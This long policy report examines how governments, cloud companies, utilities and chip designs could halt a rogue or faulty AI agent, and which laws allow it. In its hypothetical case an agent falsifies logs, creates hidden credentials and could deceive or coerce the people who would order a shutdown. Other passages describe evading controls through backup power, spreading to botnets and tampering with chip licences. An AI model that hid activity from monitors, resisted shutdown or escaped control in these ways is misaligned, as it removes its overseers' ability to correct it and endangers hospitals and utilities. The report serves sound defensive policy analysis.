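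Stopping one server may not stop the agent for long. Many businesses set up their cloud accounts to replace a failed server automatically, and the replacement would restart the agent from its saved notes. C would have to disable automatic replacement or suspend the account. Suspending the account is more reliable, but it could also take down the manufacturer's website and stock records.

Cloud companies could help halt agents from different vendors if a few cloud companies host most of the agents involved. Suppose the thousand deployers of firm B's faulty program rent servers from only three cloud companies. Responders would need to call only those three, but each would then have to find B's program among all its customers' machines. A cloud company that couldn't find the program would need a list of the deployers from firm B, and B may not know where they run it.

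A colocation data centre rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. Its operator can switch off one customer's equipment and leave the rest of the building running. The operator usually knows even less than a cloud company does about the software its customers run, because it manages the building rather than the machines.

Closing the largest data centres would not stop every agent. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. An agent program that calls a model over the internet needs even less computing power and can run on an ordinary laptop.

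### A licensed model in leased space

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an AI system that has escaped human control in six levels. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary case in which a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity at a colocation data centre.

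Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. In the table, the obstacles at rungs 1 to 3 come from this case, and those at rungs 4 to 6 are general weaknesses that Colgan and colleagues identify.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | What stands in the way |
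|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The agent gives the firm false logs, so its monitoring shows nothing |
| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has created credentials that appear on no complete list |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware |
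| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the data centre operator | The agent needs only one remaining connection |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power may keep the site running, or the agent may use computers abroad |

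At rung 3, the developer cannot switch anything off because the licence regulates what the firm may build and sell but doesn't provide for a shutdown. A developer could ask for that power before it hands over the model, for example by requiring the firm's copy to renew its permission every day. The firm would then depend on the developer's servers staying online, which a private copy helps it avoid.

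Rung 4 looks like the best chance in this case, because the operator knows where the leased machines are and can disconnect them without affecting other tenants. But the operator would have to make a difficult decision about whether to cut off a paying customer on an outsider's word while the customer's own records show nothing wrong. Colgan and colleagues note that a court order could overcome a refusal but would take time. They still see the courts as the realistic route when companies do not act voluntarily, and call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop".

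Responders would reach the last rung for one of four reasons:

- the developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons;
- the developer is unable to act;
- the agent has turned the system's own credentials and monitoring against its operators;
- nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable agent could cause all of these failures together by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. This is a serious objection to treating the rungs as independent safeguards. If each of five safeguards failed one time in ten and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. That calculation would not apply to an agent that corrupted the records everyone relies on, because it could defeat several safeguards at once.

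The ladder is meant for loss of control. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary malfunction and from misuse, where somebody can order the owner to act. A faulty purchasing agent is an ordinary malfunction, so responders could start by calling the manufacturer. In the licensed-model case, hundreds of organisations would still have to find and revoke the agent's credentials after somebody had switched off its machines.

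### Disconnecting the network

A network company can see the addresses and amount of traffic, but it usually cannot read the messages, and neither can a cloud company. It can block an address quickly, but many customers can share that address, and an agent on a rented server may be able to get a new one.

Cutting off a whole data centre is harder because a large site usually has several network connections. If four companies carry its traffic and three disconnect it, the agent can keep working through the fourth, with less capacity. Responders would have to reach every company, including any that connects to the site through an internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. Colgan and colleagues say the legal powers to compel these companies are poorly suited to the task, untested or both.

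The effect of disconnecting a server depends on where the agent's model runs. The purchasing agent's program calls models at firms A and D over the internet, so disconnecting C's server would cut the agent off from both models and from its mail and payment accounts. An agent whose model runs on the same site could keep working on the files and machines there, and could resume its attacks if somebody restored the connection too soon.

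If copies of an agent had spread around the world, responders might consider disconnecting much of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown as one of several extreme options for an imminent catastrophe. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about that study, describes two ways to attempt such a shutdown.

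One would exploit the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. A protocol error contributed to a large Facebook outage in 2021, but no central operator controls the protocol, so a deliberate shutdown would be slow and difficult. The other would disable the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Many machines around the world answer for each of the 13 root servers the article mentions. An agent could also keep using any numerical addresses it had already stored.

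Either method would also hinder the responders, who would need the internet to send revocations, compare evidence and check whether the agent had stopped.

### Cutting the electricity

A utility sees only how much power a site draws. It can disconnect the site quickly if it has the authority and equipment, but data centres commonly have batteries that take over at once, followed by generators.

This has happened on a large scale during recent faults in and around Virginia. In July 2024, 60 data centres in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid simultaneously, according to da Costa's *What Happens To The Power Grid If Thousands of AI Data Centers*. Together they had been drawing 1,500 megawatts, an average of 25 each. PJ Media's *Another AI Nightmare for the Electrical Grid* (2026) describes another case in February 2025, when a high-voltage line failed and data centres switched automatically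 to backup power.

ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a later, larger event. A line failure outside Washington led data centres to move 3.1 gigawatts of demand to backup power in about 30 seconds. The grid took 11 minutes to settle, and lights flickered as far away as Chicago.

A government that cut off power to dozens of data centres at once could cause a similar shock to the grid without stopping the machines it was targeting. The data centres in these events had equipment designed to keep them running through this kind of interruption, while the disturbance reached people who had nothing to do with them. A sudden drop in demand can damage generators, and PJ Media credits the grid operator's quick response with preventing severe damage in 2025.

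A utility's power cut would work only once somebody disabled the site's generators or their fuel ran out. Disabling them requires access to the site, and responders with that access could switch off the right machines directly. Private power plants could further limit a utility's ability to shut down a data centre. ZURB reports that Meta is funding at least a dozen gas plants, and a data centre supplied directly by such a plant would still have power after being disconnected from the public grid.

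Colgan and colleagues give five reasons they expect a shutdown order to fail, including backup power, the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, and uncertainty about which institutions have the legal authority to act. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough today.

They think the case for a power cut is strongest when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that responders can identify. In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

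### Finding the hardware and limiting the damage

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more optimistic about data centres. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they consider it technically relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that has not spread beyond data centres. This is compatible with Colgan and colleagues' warning about the grid, because a willing operator can easily switch off machines from inside a building, while an outsider who controls only the power line would find it much harder.

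In an emergency, responders first have to find the hardware the system is running on, perhaps by following a network address. In the best case, it is in a few data centres that are easy to locate. But if the system has copied itself to personal computers or to a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), tracing every copy may be practically impossible.

Governments could make the search easier by preparing for it. Barnett and colleagues grade how ready the technology is for a range of planned restrictions on AI. They give the highest grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting computing at the data-centre level, because they see no technological hurdles to these. They give the lowest grade to tracking chips remotely through features built into the hardware. The grades are preliminary, and a high one means only that governments could build the measure. Responders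 could use it in an emergency only if it were already in place.

A second group of measures would slow the system's spread. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check customers' identities more strictly, making it harder for an agent to rent servers or hire people. Defenders could look for security flaws before an agent finds them, and governments could run campaigns asking people not to help a rogue system. Most of this has to happen before the emergency. In the licensed-model case, identity checks would do little at first, because the agent operates under its deployer's verified account.

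Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether it is technically feasible to shut down a system that has already spread to personal computers. They suggest research into switching off parts of the electrical grid, using an electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying cyber weapons. Vermeer also studied a high-altitude pulse, along with specialised AI to counter the rogue system. A pulse would disable hospital computers within range as well as those running the agent, so it makes sense only against a danger greater than the damage it would cause.

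Barnett and colleagues also propose circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which would stop a failure in one part from spreading to the rest. Circuit breakers work even if no one has found the agent or knows which model it uses. For example, a parts supplier could hold any order that takes a customer above three times its usual weekly total until a person confirms it. If firm B's program made a thousand purchasing agents order too much, that rule would hold the largest orders while responders were still looking for the deployers. It would also delay orders from a factory that urgently needed extra bolts.

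## Can a remote stop be built into AI chips?

A stop built into AI chips would not depend on a data centre's operator or on the utility that supplies it. Most proposals use an operating licence, a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of work. The chip works only while it holds a valid licence, so whoever issues the licences can stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence.

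The designers chose an expiring licence over a stop signal because a chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the signal. Blocking a licence renewal would only make the chip stop sooner. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore call an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

### From request to expiry

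The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would sit throughout the chip, and each would go through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero. It generates a long random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner sends this number to the authoriser, the body that approves use of the chip.
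3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block shuts off the part of the chip it controls until another licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing a licence. The chip holds only the public key, so taking it apart would not give an attacker the secret needed to create new licences.

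Each block controls a simple part that the chip needs in order to compute correctly, such as a switch that directs data. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts they control. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

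### Competing designs

The idea of licensing AI chips is older than Petrie's design. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip, mainly to enforce US export controls. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a current licence for that particular chip. Much of the technology was already in use, for example in iPhones, which have similar features to keep out unauthorised apps. But commercial versions were not designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

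Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed a quicker option, which would put the licence check in firmware, the chip's built-in software. This might work on some existing chips within a year. Petrie later warned that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat the firmware check, and proposed the thousands of separate blocks as a more secure alternative.

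Petrie and colleagues' flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor. This processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip, so it can allow some kinds of work and block others. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

| Design | What checks the licence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
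|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | The chip's built-in software | Might work on some existing chips | One successful attack could bypass it |
| CNAS module | One hardened module | Builds on features already in use | Needs stronger physical protection |
| Petrie's blocks | Thousands of separate circuits | An attacker must defeat most of them | Requires new chips |
| FlexHEG | A second processor in a sealed enclosure | Can distinguish between some kinds of work | May slow the chip, by an unknown amount |

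*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. It puts embedded off-switches and flexHEGs in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure modules, and Ansari cites a further four years for the modules to become widespread enough. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

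*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists deploying flexHEG by 2027, in time for major data-centre construction, among its design goals. There was no prototype as of April 2026, so that date looks unachievable.

### How long a refused chip keeps running

A chip that is refused a new licence, like an agent with a revoked token, can keep working until its current permission runs out. With seven-day licences, the wait is up to seven days and averages 3.5. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 151,000 more actions in 3.5 days, compared with 900 in the earlier example of 60-minute access tokens.

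Shorter licences stop chips faster, but they make a failure at the licensing service more dangerous. The table's figures apply if each chip renews only when its licence expires and renewals are spread evenly over time.

| Licence length | Average time until a refused chip stops | Longest time | Chips stopped by a 12-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 2% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 7% |
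| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 100% |

Careful owners would renew licences early. A chip that received a new seven-day licence every day would keep running through a six-day outage, but it would also run for another 6.5 days on average after a renewal was refused.

Large models often run on several chips at once, which makes both effects stronger. If eight chips with seven-day licences and unrelated renewal times ran one copy of a model, the first chip would stop about 19 hours after renewals ended, on average. The operator could replace that chip with one that still had several days left. A 12-hour outage would interrupt about 45% of such groups, though it would stop only 7% of individual chips.

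Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection. In an emergency, they could send requests and licences by satellite or carry them on a storage device. A power failure would be harder to handle, because each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. A hospital that lost electricity would need new licences before its chips could work again, even if it had renewed its licences an hour earlier.

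The "seven days" are also approximate, because Petrie's blocks count operations rather than time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes licences for a fixed amount of computation. A chip working at half its capacity would take 14 days to use up a week's allowance.

### Any model, any workload

A chip licence works the same way whichever company made the model. It could stop an open-weight model on machines whose owner is hidden or uncooperative, where there is no model provider to call. In the earlier case of a licensed model on leased machines, an authority that knew which chips were involved could refuse to renew the licences for those chips alone. The agent might still attack hospitals and utilities for several days until the current licences expired, so responders would also want to cut its network connection.

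A chip licence is a poor way to stop the purchasing agent. Its program runs on an ordinary server that doesn't need an AI chip, so refusing to license firm A's chips would only make the agent switch to firm D.

A simple off-switch also cannot distinguish a dangerous agent's workload from a hospital's, because both involve much the same arithmetic. Even a flexHEG, which can inspect the work, cannot determine who ultimately benefits from it. One option is to slow unlicensed chips instead of stopping them. Ansari describes a RAND scheme that would cut them to 1% of their normal performance. A scan analysis that normally takes one minute would take an hour and 40 minutes.

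Petrie and colleagues propose baseline rules that would let unlicensed chips keep doing certain kinds of work. The exemptions could cover clusters too small to be dangerous, or models that authorities had approved as safe. If authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that only run models might never need a licence.

That would protect the hospital, but it could also defeat an emergency halt. Most agents run on popular models, which authorities would be most likely to approve, so a faulty purchasing program could keep using an approved model after its chips' licences expired. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may emerge long after its release. An approval that authorities could withdraw would reduce this risk but give the hospital less certainty.

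### What today's chips can do

Current AI chips have some of the parts a licence system would need. According to Ansari, the H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, checks that its firmware is properly signed, and counts the operations it performs. It can also prove to an outside computer what software it is running. NVIDIA designed these features for customers who share cloud machines, and the features do not protect the chip from physical attack.

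On November 30, NVIDIA went further on tracking by announcing that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. The software estimates a chip's location partly from how long messages take to travel. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of being sent a message must be no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

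Such measurements can usually identify a country but not a building. Fleet Intelligence also only reads data, so NVIDIA could use it to detect chips smuggled to China but not to switch them off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

NVIDIA opposes building a remote stop into AI chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 post on the company's blog, Reber writes that NVIDIA's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber objects to controls that could disable chips without the user's knowledge or consent, and notes that the company's chips are used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems. The post appeared after Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about possible tracking features in its H20 chip.

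The objection about knowledge and consent applies less to operating licences than to a hidden switch. CNAS rejects secret monitoring and back doors, and a buyer would know about the licence in advance. But the buyer would still depend on someone else to keep the chip running, which is a problem for a radar system even if its owner agreed to the licence.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers are close to requiring better tracking of AI chips, but not a remote stop. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists regular location checks and software that authenticates the chip among the possible mechanisms.

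The current bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

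The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which NVIDIA has not confirmed. Foster says the company never put the statement in writing.

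If the bill passes, companies may be able to comply through inspections or written statements, without adding anything to the chip. Even the strictest option, a chip that signals its location, would help responders find hardware but not stop it.

### Attacks on the licensing system

NVIDIA has called built-in disabling features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A chip that relies on an expiring licence has no "off" command to steal. Someone who stole the authoriser's private key could keep chips running after their licence renewal had been refused, but could not use the key to stop other people's chips. To do that, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or keep the licensing service offline until licences ran out.

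Petrie proposes storing encrypted backups in several places to protect against destruction. To prevent theft, several parties would have to cooperate to sign a licence, and different batches of chips would use different keys. These precautions conflict, because each backup is another place to guard and a missing signatory could hold up every renewal. Ansari notes that nobody has settled what should happen when a party does not respond.

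An owner could also attack the chip itself, for example by disturbing its voltage while it checks a licence, or by editing its circuits with an ion beam. Petrie replies that the owner would have to repeat the attack on thousands of blocks per chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that resists such attacks. The extra protection would take power and design effort, but space is unlikely to be the obstacle, since blocks twice as large would still occupy only 1% of an H100.

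The bigger limitation for emergency use is that Petrie set out to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, while somebody who wanted to keep an agent running might need to unlock only a few. Ansari argues that protection against governments need not be perfect if tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. That may be enough for a treaty, but an inspection months later would not stop an agent during an emergency.

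### Older chips and chips from other countries

A licence requirement would affect chips already in use only if their owners could install new firmware and did so. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates for exported chips, but an owner who wanted to avoid the licence would have strong reason to refuse the update.

Older chips' share of computing power could fall quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, older chips would provide half the computing power after ten months and about 4% after four years. But apart from those that had worn out, the older chips would still exist. Since agents need relatively little computing power, that 4% could support a great many of them.

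New chips could also be made without a licence check. CNAS points out that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so few governments would have to agree to require one. Ansari warns that this advantage may not last. Some analysts think Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in important areas, while others think Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs.

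Another bill attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip development. Importing countries also have reason to avoid chips that a foreign authority can stop, and Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative because of sovereignty concerns. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share control of the licences, but a government that distrusted the arrangement could still buy chips without a licence check wherever they were on sale.

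## Who can legally order a halt, and what would proposed laws change?

Governments have little law written specifically for halting AI agents quickly. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, executive orders, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none in force covers servers, chips or the power supply.

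The seven are the European Union's AI Act, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese rules, and a California law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The others provide for suspending a service, removing unlawful content or ending one customer's right to use a system.

The ratio makes stopping rules look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international agreements, technical standards and company policies, most of them voluntary. If the chatbot laws were counted as one and those twelve were left out, the ratio would be seven out of sixteen.

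Perez also excluded measures aimed at a single user, although suspending one customer's account may be the best way to stop a faulty agent. The survey covers only instruments written for AI, but courts and agencies can use more general powers. Courts and agencies were responsible for 99 of the 241 stops in Perez's study of past incidents.

### The European Union's stop button

Several provisions of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, give the power to stop an AI system, but some of them do not apply yet.

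| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Requires a built-in way to stop high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 26 | Requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system that presents a risk | The same dates |
| Articles 79 to 83 | Let national authorities restrict, withdraw or recall AI systems | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 93 | Lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |

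Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and AI in medical devices. The supplier must build the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. No public authority has the power to use that button or procedure. The Act does not define a safe state. For an agent whose work is spread over several firms, what counts as safe would depend on which stop point somebody used and which records survived.

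Under article 26, an employer that uses an agent to screen applicants must suspend it if the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed. The employer must also inform the supplier and the national authority. Other employers can keep using the same agent in the meantime. Perez points out that the supplier writes the instructions, and that the employer has no independent way to discover risks the instructions leave out.

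The European Union postponed both articles in 2026 because technical standards were late and several national authorities were not yet in place. The articles take effect in 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and in 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling new units of the same model. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 might never need a stop button. But agents change so often that many would probably lose the exemption. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless.

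The purchasing agent would probably fall outside both articles, because buying parts is not on the list of high-risk uses.

National authorities can already order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system if they evaluate it and find that it breaks the rules and presents a risk. The Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that customers are already using. The operator has at most 15 working days to comply, and the authority can set a shorter deadline. The authority has to evaluate the system first, so this procedure suits a defective product better than an agent that acts every two seconds.

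### Withdrawing a model from the European market

Article 93 comes closer to what a halt across vendors would need. It covers general-purpose models, such as those of firms A and D, regardless of what the agents built on them do. The Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

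Before making such a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the provider. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the provider can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes less formal technical dialogues as the AI Office's preferred first step. The Commission could skip the formal dialogue in an emergency, but article 93 sets no emergency timetable.

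Requests to the three companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini could affect a large share of Europe's agents. But the agent programs would keep running, and copies of open-weight models already downloaded would still work.

Different authorities may also be responsible for different parts of the same agent. Under the amended Act, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose model and software come from the same company. If firm A sold its own purchasing agent, the AI Office would usually supervise both the model and the software. But the manufacturer's agent combines A's model with B's program, so the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent.

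A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system the office supervises. The office then has up to four months to decide whether to act.

Perez finds that the Act sets the order in which companies inform one another, but not the order in which they take action. A supplier that corrects a fault must tell its distributors and deployers, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The supplier must also report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for the most serious disruptions.

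Responsibility can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. If a recruitment firm puts its own name on another company's hiring agent, the firm takes on the supplier's legal duties, including the duty to provide a stop button, even though the original company may still run the software. The original company must give the firm information and reasonable technical access, but mainly so that the firm can show that the system meets the Act's requirements. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it added fines for failing to cooperate in this way but did not add a duty to help with an emergency stop.

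### Korea, Vietnam and China

A Korean provision from 2020 comes closer to an emergency power. It lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The agency head can make the request to anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides services based on it, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

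That is an unusually wide range of recipients. In a dangerous case, an agency could send requests to firms A and D as model providers, B as the program's developer and the manufacturer as its user. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a request might reach a company that has nothing to activate. The law also does not make any one agency responsible for sending requests. An agent that only bought too many bolts would not meet the condition of imminent physical harm.

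Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. It also provides for research into how to carry out the emergency shutdown described in the 2020 provision.

Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law on stopping AI. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

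In Vietnam, systems that were running before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. In the meantime, the authorities can have one of these systems suspended or shut down if they determine that it could cause serious harm. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the regulated company's own judgment: this Vietnamese power and Korea's emergency shutdown.

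China's rules mainly concern the content AI services produce for users. Under measures from 2023, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Another set, in force since July 2026, requires providers of services that imitate human interaction to restrict or stop the service if they discover a major security threat, and to keep the relevant records. This is one of the few rules on preserving evidence during a halt. Fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, which would mean little to a large company, but regulators can also order the service to stop.

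The 2023 measures also cover services offered from outside mainland China, and the internet regulator can notify other bodies to take technical measures against them. This power is unusual because it lets one authority enlist other bodies, which a halt involving several companies would require.

According to Perez, Japan's AI law does not give anyone the power to order a halt, and Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

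### What American officials can do now

No US law gives officials a dedicated power to stop a running AI system. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June relied on export controls, which govern foreign access to a product. An executive order signed a week earlier set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models before wider release. It also assigned security tasks to five senior officials, but put none of them in charge and gave none the power to halt a model.

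The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about halting a system. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or pausing the development or release of dangerous models, but Perez found no commitment in them to stop a model that is already running.

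State laws mostly require companies to report incidents. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York will require a report within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But neither law gives the office that receives the report authority to stop the model.

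The only binding American stop rule in Perez's survey concerns labels on AI-generated content. Since August 2026, California has required AI companies to embed hidden information about a file's origin in the content their systems produce. If a business licenses such a system and modifies it so that it can no longer embed this information, the AI company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering the change. The business must then stop using the system, and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce this. The revocation does not affect other customers. The rule would not apply to an agent that caused physical harm but labelled its output correctly.

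### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal to fill the gap in U.S. law is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The office of its sponsor, Rep. Lieu, quotes a supporter who argues that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. As of October 5, PolicyRisk listed cosponsors from both parties but no recorded votes. The details below come from the text Lieu published, dated ten days before the bill was introduced.

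The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Some older models would therefore stop being covered as computing became cheaper. For example, a model that needed $150 million worth of computing would no longer be covered once prices had fallen by a third.

A company would have to meet all of these conditions:

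- it operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one;
- it offers the technology to others through an online service or programming interface;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The law would therefore not at first cover a developer with a very powerful model but few sales. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update these definitions every year. The secretary would consider factors including the burden on small businesses and how developers distribute their models' parameters.

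The law would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, and shut the technology down completely. They would also have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that they or the secretary had identified as a risk, which would include blocking a single faulty agent program.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

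- somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

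Only the incident involving deaths or economic damage requires harm to have occurred. The loss-of-control scenario is so broad that it might cover many ordinary faults, since a faulty agent often pursues something nobody wanted. Yet the secretary could not use the emergency power until an incident had occurred, even if serious harm was clearly imminent. A company would need the means to suspend a risky account before then.

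Before issuing an order, the secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify affected users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The secretary would then verify that it had complied through an audit, an inspection or technical records. Few existing laws require anyone to check that a stop has worked.

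### Appeals and fines

A company could challenge an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If no answer came, the request would fail. The company's model could therefore be switched off for up to a week before the company learned the result.

The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill does not specify whether the court could suspend the order during the review. It also sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restarting the model, and Perez criticises both omissions.

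Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the maximum fine for disobeying an order would be almost fifteen times that. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more than the maximum fine each day, so the threat of a lawsuit by the attorney general might matter more to it.

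### Two recent cases under the proposed law

The bill would probably not have authorised the order against Anthropic in June. Amazon's researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, but nothing public suggests that any of the listed incidents had occurred. The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses.

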